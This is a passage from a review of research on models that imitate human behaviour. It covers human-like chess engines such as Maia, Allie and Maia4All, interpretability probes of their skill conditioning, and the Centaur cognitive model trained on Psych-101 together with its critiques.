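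The search made a much larger difference to Allie's playing strength. Zhang and colleagues put several versions of Allie and Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 games against them. Without search, Allie matched more than half of strong players' moves but performed at a level of only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. With search, it performed at 2528. Across all ratings, search reduced the average gap between Allie's performance and its opponents' ratings from 127 points to 49.

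In a survey after the games, several players complained that Allie blundered late in the game. Yet Allie's predictions of human moves become more accurate as a game goes on. Compounding error may partly explain this mismatch, since the accuracy test uses only positions from games between people. But the complaints are weak evidence because the players knew they were facing a program.

The clearest sign that calculation matters comes from the very best players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish to evaluate each of Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, then trained a small network on human games to adjust Maia-3's probabilities using these evaluations. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Predictions improved most where Maia-3's top prediction had a tactical flaw and the human player avoided it. Versions trained on the same data without the evaluations did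 not show this improvement.

Only 105 people in the test data had such high ratings. Carlson also had to remove accounts that used chess programs, which made up at least three quarters of the raw data at this level. Any that remained would make Stockfish seem better at predicting human moves than it is. Between 2500 and 2800, the predictions improved by less than 1%. But in that range Carlson ran Stockfish only on the slower games, a small part of the total, so the result is only weak evidence about whether those players calculate.

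### Predicting one particular player

A rating measures how well someone plays but not their style, such as whether they attack whenever they can or defend patiently. Researchers had earlier adapted Maia to individuals by fine-tuning it on each person's games, but this improved accuracy only with about 5,000 games per person. Playing that many games takes around 1,000 hours, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done it.

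*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of games needed to model an individual player to 20. Its model, Maia4All, starts from Maia-2 and replaces the numbers that represent a rating band with numbers that represent a person. Training has three steps.

1. The researchers fine-tune the whole network on a set of prototype players, who have played many games and cover the full range of ratings. Each prototype gets their own list of numbers.
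2. For a new player, another network compares the available games with those of the prototypes. The new player starts with the numbers of a similar prototype.
3. Training on the new player's games then adjusts only that player's numbers and leaves the rest of the network alone.

With 20 games, accuracy on the new players' moves rose from 51.4% to 53.2%, about the same gain as the earlier method got from 5,000 games. Fine-tuning Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games barely improved accuracy.

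These gains are small, and they have been even smaller for elite players. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. Players do have individual styles, since software can reliably identify a player from a few games. But a style may show in only a small share of moves, with many players of the same strength likely to choose most of the others.

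Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of style because it penalises natural variation. They reduced every move to a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into 225 cells, and compared how often the player's moves and the model's moves landed in each cell. Their measure is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The adapted model differed from the player by 0.141, while two sets of games by the same player differed by 0.046 on average. Adding a search reduced the model's difference to 0.101 but also lowered its accuracy to 26.3%.

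A model matches a player only in aggregate if it plays the right kinds of moves with the right frequency but at the wrong moments. Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may not even reflect style, because searching and compressing the moves onto a map could each reduce the differences between any two sets of moves.

### The clock

People play worse when they are short of time. Maia, Maia-2 and Maia-3 could not learn this, because their developers discarded the rest of each game once a player had less than 30 seconds left. Zhang and colleagues kept these moves in Allie's training data but did not give the model the remaining time as input. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) studies what happens when a model has this information.

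The researchers trained two nearly identical models, with the same design as Maia-3, on 1.8 billion positions. The clock-aware model received the length of the game, the time each player had left, and how long the last eight moves had taken. For the clock-blind model, they set these inputs to zero. On new games, the clock-aware model matched 56.2% of human moves and the clock-blind model 55.5%. When a player had less than 5% of their starting time left, the gap grew from 0.7 percentage points to 2.4 (59.1% against 56.6%).

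The models differed more clearly in the quality of their moves. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each model's probabilities, so that the models made mistakes as well as playing popular moves, and evaluated the moves with Stockfish. Chess programs measure mistakes in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. Compared with the best move available, people lost an average of 60 centipawns per move when they had plenty of time and 136 when they had less than 5% of their time left. The clock-aware model stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout. The clock-blind model played slightly worse than people when there was plenty of time, and in severe time trouble it lost 14.9 fewer centipawns per move than they did. It had learned one average level of play for situations in which people play at very different levels.

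But positions in time trouble also tend to come late in the game, and some may be harder to play. To separate the effect of the clock from the effect of the board, Dziwniel and Lu took positions in which a player had been short of time. They left the board unchanged but altered the clock-aware model's inputs for the remaining time and the recent moves to describe a player in no hurry.

| Who chose the move | Information about time | Blunders |
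|---|---|---|
| People | The real clock | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model | The real clock | 11.4% |
| Clock-aware model | Plenty of time | 9.0% |
| Clock-blind model | None | 9.5% |

Giving the model a false clock that showed no time pressure lowered its blunder rate by 2.4 percentage points, to 9.0%. The remaining blunders occur without time pressure, so they come from the positions and the players' ratings.

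In a second test, a larger clock-aware model with 79 million parameters predicted human moves 4.9 percentage points more often than Maia-3 when players were in severe time trouble. Differences in the two models' training data could have explained this lead, but it shrank by 4.3 points when Dziwniel and Lu replaced each position's time information with that of a random position from a similar type of game. The clock-aware model led by only 0.4 points on the kind of positions that Maia-3's developers used for testing, where players were not in time trouble.

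The difference in accuracy between the original pair appeared again in all three pairs of shorter training runs, but the blunder rates come from a single run of each model. These rates also don't show that people would blunder on 9.0% of these boards if they had more time. Players may be short of time because they found the game difficult, so having little time left may be partly a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Changing an input shows what the model's output depends on, but a person's play may depend on other things.

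People in a hurry blunder because they have no time to check their moves. The model does the same amount of computation whatever the clock shows, but it has learned that certain mistakes are more common when little time is left. It has learned how time pressure affects thinking time in the same way. In severe time trouble, people moved after 1.2 seconds on average. The clock-aware model predicted 1.3 seconds, while the clock-blind model predicted 3.1.

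### What a low rating changes inside Maia-2

Maia-2 chooses moves that a weak player would when it is given a low rating. The low rating might remove information about the position from the network's internal values, or it might leave the information there but reduce its influence on the choice of move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Playing Dumb*.

They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting, switches to the best move at some higher setting, and plays that move at every setting above it. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. They also listed 172 chess concepts that a computer can check exactly, such as whether a given piece is under threat.

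They trained a probe for each concept, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal values whether the concept is present on the board. The probes were right about 96% of the time on average, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point between rating settings. A probe trained at one setting also worked well at the others, so the network represents the concepts in much the same way at every level. Maia-2 may therefore leave a piece to be captured at the lowest setting even though its internal values indicate that the piece is under threat.

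To find out whether this information could lead to better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the network's output layer, which turns the internal values into scores for the moves and holds 8% of the parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where that concept mattered and the best move as the right answer. On new positions of the same kind, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% at ratings below 1200, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% in the highest rating band they report.

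Two further results limit how far the new layer, which was trained on the right moves, could have learned to play well by itself. First, when Jiao and colleagues trained the layer only on internal values from the highest rating setting, it still found the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest setting. The low-rating values were not in its training data, so they must contain much the same information as the high-rating values, in much the same form. Second, a layer trained for one concept did not make Maia-2 a better player in general. On positions that involved other concepts, it did worse than the original layer at all but the lowest ratings.

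This second result also shows how much help the training gave. Each layer worked on positions that the researchers had selected because a certain concept mattered there. A chess teacher gives similar help by telling a pupil to look for threats to the queen before choosing a move. Many pupils would then find the right move, but that wouldn't mean they had already found it and decided not to play it. The experiment shows that the information needed for a good move is available at the low setting, but not that Maia-2 first works out the good move and then rejects it.

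In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead of retraining any part of Maia-2. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal values down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. When they amplified the features linked to the relevant concept, the share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised it to only 16.3%. The effect was smaller than that of retraining, but it is better evidence that the concepts influence Maia-2's own choice of moves.

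Some of this stability follows from the way Maia-2 is built. Its first layers extract features from the board before the rating has any influence, so the layers that use the rating receive the same simple facts about the position at every setting. More complicated judgements may behave differently. When Tang and colleagues introduced Maia-2, they probed it for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, an estimate of who is winning. After the layers that use the rating, the probes recovered this evaluation better at high ratings than at low ones, but they detected whether a player still had both bishops equally well at all ratings. Jiao and colleagues tested only concepts that can be read off the current board and left plans that take several moves for later work.

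The experiments involved no people, so they don't establish that Maia-2 makes a beginner's mistakes for a different reason from a beginner. Human beginners also fail to use what they know. Someone who has just lost their queen can often see at once that it was under attack, and would have said so if asked a move earlier. Researchers would have to show beginners the same positions and ask them about the same concepts. If the beginners recognised the threats but blundered anyway, the model would resemble them more closely than its training required. If they missed the threats, the model would be making the same mistakes with more information than they had.

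### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Maia-3 also takes a rating as an input, so researchers can change the strength of its play without changing its parameters. Litman (September 2026) used this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* to study which parts of the network the model relies on at different ratings. He studied a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which compute attention in parallel.

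Litman switched off each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the network's score for a certain move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers where switching off heads had a larger effect. For example, if switching off heads changes the score by a total of 3 in layer 2, 1 in layer 6 and 0 in the other layers, the average depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the total for layer 6 rises to 3, the average becomes (2 × 3 + 6 × 3) / 6 = 4.

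He began with forks of the king and queen, which are moves that attack both pieces at once. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, the average depth increased at every step. It rose by a total of 0.88 layers for forks by a knight and by between 0.52 and 0.55 for forks by other pieces. More than half of the increase for knights came between ratings of 700 and 1100.

Other moves also shifted to deeper layers, though by less. They included quiet moves that threaten nothing and outright blunders, which shifted by between 0.21 and 0.32 layers. The greater depth does not simply reflect greater confidence. Maia-3 gives good moves a higher probability at higher ratings, but it gives blunders a lower one, and they shifted deeper too.

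Individual heads show a pattern similar to the example above. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. The head in layer 5 seems to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could attack them. These results are compatible with what Jiao and colleagues found in Maia-2, where basic information about the board is present at every rating and the rating changes how the model uses it. They also suggest that the model may lack some of the more specialised calculations at low rating settings, which Jiao and colleagues' 172 concepts would not necessarily reveal.

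Litman draws a parallel with people. In 2023 van Opheusden and colleagues found that players plan further ahead as they gain expertise, and that this explains much of their improvement. The networks change in the same direction as they get stronger, although a stronger network might instead have recognised forks in earlier layers, so that later layers could build on the result.

However, an extra layer is another step in processing the current position, whereas looking one move further ahead means considering another possible position. If depth in the network corresponded to planning depth, the winning move should have shifted further in puzzles with longer solutions. Litman measured how much deeper the winning move shifted than the best alternative in the same position. The difference was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of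 error.

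## Centaur: one model of choices in 160 psychology experiments

Maia and its successors predict people in a single game, and models in psychology are usually just as narrow. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained one model, Centaur, on choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of participants it hadn't been trained on better than specialised models did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. Researchers disagree about how Centaur does this, and about whether a model that predicts behaviour also helps to explain it.

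### Writing experiments out as text

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues looked for experiments whose trial-by-trial results were public and that they could put into words without losing much information. They transcribed the experiments by hand, keeping close to the original instructions. The tasks include choosing between slot machines, remembering letters and predicting the weather from a set of cards.

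The table splits a shortened example from a space-travel game into parts. In the real transcripts, double angle brackets mark each key the participant pressed.

| Text | What it records | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| (In short: take spaceship F or V to planet M or S, then ask an alien for treasure) | Instructions | No |
| "You are presented with spaceships V and F." | Options | No |
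| "You press V." | First choice | Only the V |
| "You end up on planet M and see aliens G and W." | Result and new options | No |
| "You press G." | Second choice | Only the G |
| "You find 1 piece of space treasure." | Outcome | No |

Psychologists call this the two-step task, and much of the argument about Centaur concerns it. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a critique of Centaur. Each spaceship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30%, and each alien's chance of having treasure drifts slowly.

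Suppose a participant takes spaceship V, lands on the planet it rarely reaches, and finds treasure. In model-free learning, people repeat choices that were rewarded, so they would take V again. In model-based learning, people consider the routes, so they would switch to F, which usually flies to that planet. Most people use some of both.

### Training a small part of a large model

Centaur starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model made by Meta with 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues left all of these unchanged and added small matrices beside the existing ones, a technique called low-rank adaptation. A layer of the original network multiplies its input X by a large matrix W. With the addition, it computes

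Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where training adjusts only L₁ and L₂, and the constant α sets how strongly they affect the result. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. In Centaur, L₁ would then have 8,192 rows and 8 columns, and L₂ 8 rows and 8,192 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.2% as many as W. Across the whole network, the added parameters amount to 0.15% of the original ones.

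Training took about five days on a single graphics processor and went through the data once. Longer training led to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

The main test used the held-out 10% of participants. Three further tests used experiments not in Psych-101. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

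| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choosing between three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%, to the choice the person made. Llama typically gave it 56%, and the specialised models 57%.

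The magic carpets change only the story. The three slot machines change the structure of the task, but only slightly, since Psych-101 includes games with two machines and games with more than three. Centaur's large lead there is partly due to the specialised model's poor performance. Binz and colleagues had fitted that model to a game with two machines, and its score of 0.98 is close to the 1.10 (ln 3) that random guessing would get. The logic problems are the furthest from the training data, because the researchers had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101.

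They also tried six other new experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur scored better than Llama in all six, though in one the difference could easily be due to chance. Versions of Llama fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason predicted people's choices no better than the original, so the improvement came from the behavioural data and not from fine-tuning as such.

The comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, as Namazova and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Psychologists normally fit such a model to one person and test it on further choices by the same person. Here each model had a single set of parameters for all participants. Centaur also has one set of parameters, but it receives each participant's earlier choices as text and can adjust its predictions to that person.

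In a separate analysis, Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach, for two experiments. One was about gambles and the other about smaller payments now or larger ones later. Centaur did better than the estimated ceiling. This is possible because the usual way of estimating it treats each choice as independent of the others, while Centaur can use patterns that run through a session. When the researchers gave it each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and got about halfway to the ceiling. This suggests that its lead in these two experiments came from using participants' earlier choices.

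### Letting the model make the choices

Binz and colleagues also ran three open-loop tests, in which Centaur's own choices became the history for its next ones.

When Centaur simulated participants in the two-step task, some were model-free learners, some were model-based and others were in between, in roughly the proportions found among people, so it had learned more than the behaviour of an average participant. In another game, the player had to predict the decisions of either a person or an artificial opponent. Centaur predicted the human decisions 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35% of the time, and people show a similar gap.

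The third test was the horizon task, a game with two slot machines. The player makes four instructed choices, then either one or six free ones. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense with six choices left, because the player can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1 per choice, close to people's 52.8, and favoured the less familiar machine to a similar degree.

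Namazova and colleagues repeated the horizon task and came to a less favourable conclusion. In this task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and then choose the better machine increasingly often. Centaur's simulated participants did neither to a comparable extent, although it predicted real participants' choices about as well as a specialised model did. Both results can be right, because a model can explore about as much as people do on average but at the wrong times. The experiment varies the number of remaining choices, though, so a simulation that doesn't respond to it as people do is of little use for planning a new version.

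Another of their tests was a reversal task. One slot machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the two swapped without warning. People usually switch machines within several trials. To see why good predictions are not enough here, imagine a participant who picks the first machine for 54 trials and the second for the next 46. A model that always gives a probability of 0.99 to repeating the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 occasions after the first trial. Its average score is

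(98 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 99 = 0.06,

which is excellent. Yet this model takes no account of rewards. When it makes its own choices, it switches about once in a hundred trials, and the swap has no influence on when.

Centaur predicted choices in the reversal task better than Llama but adapted less reliably when it played the task itself. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it switched back and forth as if at random. Llama's behaviour was closer to the expected pattern. The choices the models had to predict came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so the prediction result does not measure how well Centaur predicts humans. This limitation does not affect the finding that Centaur adapted poorly when it played.

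The last test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Psych-101 does not include. The player works out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice. Centaur kept following old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do. A specialised model was better at both predicting people's choices and playing like them.

These failures resemble those of the cloned drivers, because a simulated session soon contains a history that no person would produce, such as twenty consecutive choices of a machine that has stopped paying. One proposed use for Centaur is to try out experiments on simulated participants before recruiting real ones. The evidence supports this for some tasks and measures, and researchers would have to check each new task or measure against people.

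### Response times and brain scans

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to predict nearly four million response times, which it had not been trained to do. People generally take longer over a choice when they are more uncertain, a regularity known as Hick's law. The researchers therefore predicted response times from the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is 0.69 for a 50/50 choice between two options and 0.33 for 90/10. Predictions based on Centaur's probabilities accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialised models'.

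Da Pelo and colleagues object that this counts the same success twice. The entropy is calculated from the choice probabilities, so a model that better estimates how people's choices are spread will automatically be better at identifying the choices they find hard. Centaur itself does not take longer over a hard choice. The objection is good if the response times are meant as evidence about how Centaur works, but the result is still useful for predicting how long people will take.

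The brain-imaging test used recordings of 94 people playing the two-step task in a scanner that measures blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Binz and colleagues recorded Centaur's internal values at the same points in the game. For each person and brain region, they used two blocks of the recording to fit a linear formula that predicts brain activity from these values, then tested the formula on a third block. Centaur's values predicted brain activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared, and much better than a specialised model's.

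Centaur's predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand. Participants pressed the keys with that hand, and the researchers acknowledge that Centaur's accuracy at predicting choices may explain the result. If so, the scan test partly measures the same thing as the choice test. A second test used scans of five people reading sentences, a task unrelated to the training. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, which was barely significant after combining all the layers.

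Da Pelo and colleagues argue that even a strong correlation between the model's internal values and brain activity would be weak evidence of a shared process, because the model and the person receive the same instructions, options and feedback. Any system that tracks these will have internal values that correlate with brain activity.

### Recalling 256 digits

After Binz and colleagues released Centaur, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested it on tasks with well-known human limits. A news story in *Science*, O'Grady (2025), *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, describes two of the results. People can commonly repeat about seven digits from memory, while Centaur recalled up to 256. In a test of reaction time, Bowers and his colleagues could get Centaur to respond in one millisecond, which no person could do.

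The memory result arises because the digits remain in Centaur's input, and a transformer's attention layers can draw on any part of that input, however long ago it appeared. Psych-101 does include a test of digit memory, so Centaur's training data included people forgetting. Centaur apparently learned how often people make mistakes in the situations it was trained on, without acquiring a limited memory that would produce such mistakes elsewhere. The reaction time failure is different. Centaur has no internal clock corresponding to human thinking time, so it generates any reaction time as text, like the rest of its output.

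In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues argue that the original tests were not severe enough to uncover such problems. Most human limits stay the same when a familiar experiment has new participants or a familiar task has a new story. The criticism is fair, because the Centaur paper's central claim is that the model can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words, which includes digit-memory tests. One remedy is to build human limits into the model, as Binz and Schulz partly did with their model's rate of forgetting.

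Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, raise a related problem with the comparison. The participants in Psych-101 looked at screens, often under time pressure, while Centaur reads a text description of the same events without the time pressure. In a go/no-go task, for instance, people must respond quickly to some signals and hold back at others, and they make mistakes because they are hurrying. Giving people the text version would show how much the translation into text changes their choices, but nobody had done so when Orr and colleagues wrote.

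### Does Centaur use the task or only the pattern of choices?

A model could predict people's choices from patterns in them, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice, without using the task. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* by altering the transcripts of four experiments. They chose these four because Centaur had done especially well on them.

In one version, they deleted the instructions and kept the record of each trial. In another, they deleted everything except the participant's key presses. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, regardless of the other text. A model that followed this order would predict the participants' choices very poorly, because they had pressed other keys too.

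Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four experiments when the instructions were removed or replaced with false ones, and it beat Llama in two. It beat the specialised models in two experiments when it was given only the key presses. It did significantly worse with every altered transcript than with the full one. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

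The results for the key presses support part of this conclusion. In two experiments, Centaur used only the sequence of choices and still outperformed models that were also given information about the options and rewards. The results for the false instructions are harder to interpret. Centaur's task is to predict what comes next in a record of human behaviour, and the record showed a participant who was not pressing J every time. A person asked to predict that participant's next choice would also disregard the instruction to always press J. Deleting the instructions isn't a decisive test either, because the rest of the transcript often makes the task clear. In a gardening experiment, for example, each trial describes a tree, the participant's decision to plant it or not, and the resulting points.

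Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in either study, gave a similar assessment in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*. He thought four experiments could not refute the general approach, but that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof".

Oh and Gobet took up that burden in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026). They trained their own smaller models on Psych-101 with much the same recipe, then removed information from the transcripts of 27 experiments in stages. To compare experiments with different numbers of options, they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

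R = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with the full text),

where k is the number of options. Suppose there are two options, so that guessing scores 0.69, and a model's score worsens from 0.45 to 0.49. Then R = 0.20 / 0.24 = 0.83, and the model has kept 83% of its advantage. At R = 0 it does no better than guessing, and below 0 it does worse.

| What the model received | Average R |
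|---|---|
| The full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words such as "some points" in place of the options and results | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a list of the possible responses | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions did little harm, as Liu and Ding had also found. Hiding the content of the options and results did much more, accounting for 75.7% of the total fall in R, compared with 12.5% for the instructions and 11.7% for the remaining layout of the trials. The models therefore do not depend on the sequence of choices alone, at least in most experiments. An earlier study by Xie and Zhu had found that the choices alone were enough for good predictions. Oh and Gobet confirmed this for the two tasks of that study in which each trial builds on the last, but it did not hold on average across the 27.

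The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A model that only lacked information should guess, with an R of about 0. These models did worse than guessing, so the altered text must also have misled them. They had never been trained on transcripts in which a player wins "some points", so part of the fall may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the missing information. Training new models on the altered transcripts would separate the two explanations.

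A second experiment avoids this problem because it only changes the order of the trials. In one task, people saw three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. Each trial was independent, so the order of earlier trials should not matter, and shuffling them barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In the task where people chose between money now and money later, each offer depended on the participant's previous answer. Shuffling those trials did change the predictions, as it should. This suggests the models had learned something about how each task was organised, although the evidence comes from just two tasks.

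### Prediction and explanation

Even if Centaur passed all these tests, its critics would still deny that it explained anything. O'Grady reports that Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital clock and an analogue clock, which show the same time but work quite differently.

Orr and colleagues add that a theory has to rule something out. ACT-R and Soar, two long-established computer models of the mind, are made of explicit parts, such as a memory whose contents become harder to retrieve over time. No serious theory of this kind would allow memories to get stronger the longer they go unused, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur's training method would fit data with these patterns as readily as real data, so Centaur's success on human data is not evidence that it contains anything specific to human minds.

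The argument is convincing about the method but applies less clearly to the trained model, which learned from human data and may have picked up some human-like steps. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal computations to find out.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to judge Centaur's internal workings from its design. They listed what human learning in the two-step task requires and gave Centaur a score of 0.17 out of 1. It got credit for keeping information available between the first choice and the outcome, but not for having a limited memory, updating its parameters after each outcome, or working out a spaceship's value from its routes and the value of each planet. Centaur's design rules out the first two of these, but the researchers are assuming that it lacks the third. They accept that Centaur behaves as if it used the routes, and withhold the credit because the network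 has no explicit component for them. But Maia-2 had no explicit component for threatened pieces either, and probes still found that information in its internal values.

They also gave five general language models a description of how rewards work in the two-step task, and reported that these models, which had not been trained on Psych-101, fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. That would be another case of different processes giving similar output, but the measurement is weak. The researchers could not see the models' probabilities, so they asked the models to make each of 300 choices 150 times and counted the answers. They did this at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to produce the most likely answer every time, so the frequencies can be very different from the model's probabilities. They advise against treating the scores as strictly comparable with Centaur's.

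Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They argue that Centaur is not a general model of the mind at all. They imagine a demon that can describe any task perfectly, including the procedure a participant uses to perform it. The demon compares all 12,720 possible pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments and finds no differences in what Centaur does. In every case, the model reads the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and continues it, whereas a person does different things when playing slot machines and when memorising letters.

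The demon's verdict depends on how detailed a description it uses. In a coarse enough description, a brain also does only one thing, turning signals from the senses into movements. If Centaur does different calculations when it reads about slot machines than when it reads about letters, a more detailed description would distinguish the two tasks. Whether Centaur does so is again a question about its internal workings, which the demon's argument does not cover.

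Both groups accept that Centaur is not yet a theory of the mind, but they disagree about whether it can become one. Binz and colleagues call it a step towards a theory and leave turning it into one to future research. Orr and colleagues deny that this can be done, because a theory of the mind consists of mechanisms and Centaur proposes none.

### Small models and the limits of prediction

Oh and Gobet agree with the critics about explanation but think that such models have another use. They trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, all much smaller than Centaur. For familiar experiments, size mattered very little. Their reproduction of Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.524 on new participants, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.513 when its added matrices had 64 columns instead of Centaur's 8. (These scores are averages over a different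 set of tasks from the 0.44 reported earlier.)

More data of the same kind would not help much either. Each time the number of participants doubled, the largest model's score improved by less, from 0.016 for the first doubling to 0.008 for the last.

The results differed on experiments outside Psych-101. Oh and Gobet used 18 of these from Psych-201, a newer and larger collection. The table compares the best model not trained on human choices with the eight models best suited to comparing model sizes.

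| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fine-tuned models, best to worst | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Best model without fine-tuning (14 billion parameters) | 0.647 | 0.869 |

All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the one without fine-tuning on familiar experiments, but only three did on new experiments. A small model can learn the 160 experiments about as well as a large one, but it generalizes less well. For an unfamiliar experiment, a large model without fine-tuning is often the better choice.

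Because models of such different sizes reach nearly the same score on familiar experiments, Oh and Gobet suggest that the models are close to the noise ceiling and propose using them to estimate it. Suppose that guessing scores 0.69 in some experiment, a psychologist's theory scores 0.60 and a fine-tuned model scores 0.50. The theory then accounts for 0.09 of the 0.19 that is known to be predictable, or a little under half. Without the model, the psychologist could not tell whether the theory was poor or the participants' choices were hard to predict.

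Such an estimate can only be a minimum, since a better model might find patterns that all of these missed. The models share their training data and nearly all of their training method, so they could all miss the same patterns. Oh and Gobet accept that the limit may come from the method, and mention other researchers who train models to reason in writing before predicting a choice. They trust the estimates only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

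### Using Centaur to improve a simpler model

Researchers can also examine the gap between a theory and the ceiling one choice at a time, by looking for choices that the large model predicts well but the theory does not. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product as good (1) or bad (0).

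The researchers began by asking DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to describe what the participants were doing. It suggested, among other things, that people choose the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and compared it with other models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor predictions and additional adjustable parameters, so a lower score is better. The formula scored 181.7, which was better than the three strategies the original study had considered but worse than Centaur's 72.5.

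They then inspected the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, and a more reliable expert had favoured it. People evidently did not save the best expert for ties. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations:

value of a product = σ × (r₁ + 0.5r₂ + 0.25r₃ + 0.125r₄) + (1 − σ) × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄),

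where r₁ to r₄ are the ratings, starting with the best expert's, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a person favours the better experts. The product with the higher value is the more likely choice.

For example, suppose the first and fourth experts like product A, and the second, third and fourth like product B. Under the original rule, everyone should choose B because it has three good ratings and A has two. Under the new formula, A is worth 1.125σ + 2(1 − σ) and B is worth 0.875σ + 3(1 − σ), so A has the higher value for anyone whose σ is above 0.8.

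The new formula scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and psychologists can interpret it as a description of how people choose. It also changed the conclusion of the original study, which had favoured a strategy of weighting each expert by how often they were right. Centaur identified choices that were predictable after all, but the researchers had to work out why. They tested the formula on the same participants whose choices they had used to develop it, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

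## Which language models act most like people: Psych-201 and simulated individuals

Centaur started from a base model, but most people who use a language model in place of human participants use a post-trained assistant. In May 2026 Binz and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions on a new dataset, Psych-201, and the base model predicted human behaviour better in almost every pair. They also found that a short description of the participant barely improved the predictions. Researchers who gave models much more information about each person have had better results, but mainly on survey questions.

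### Base models and their post-trained versions

Psych-201 contains 25,906,599 responses by 208,021 people, about 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101. Binz and colleagues asked for contributions on social media, and researchers sent in transcripts of their own experiments. The collection includes studies of children, comparisons between countries and many tasks about language. In one language task, participants read strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press a key to indicate whether each is an English word.

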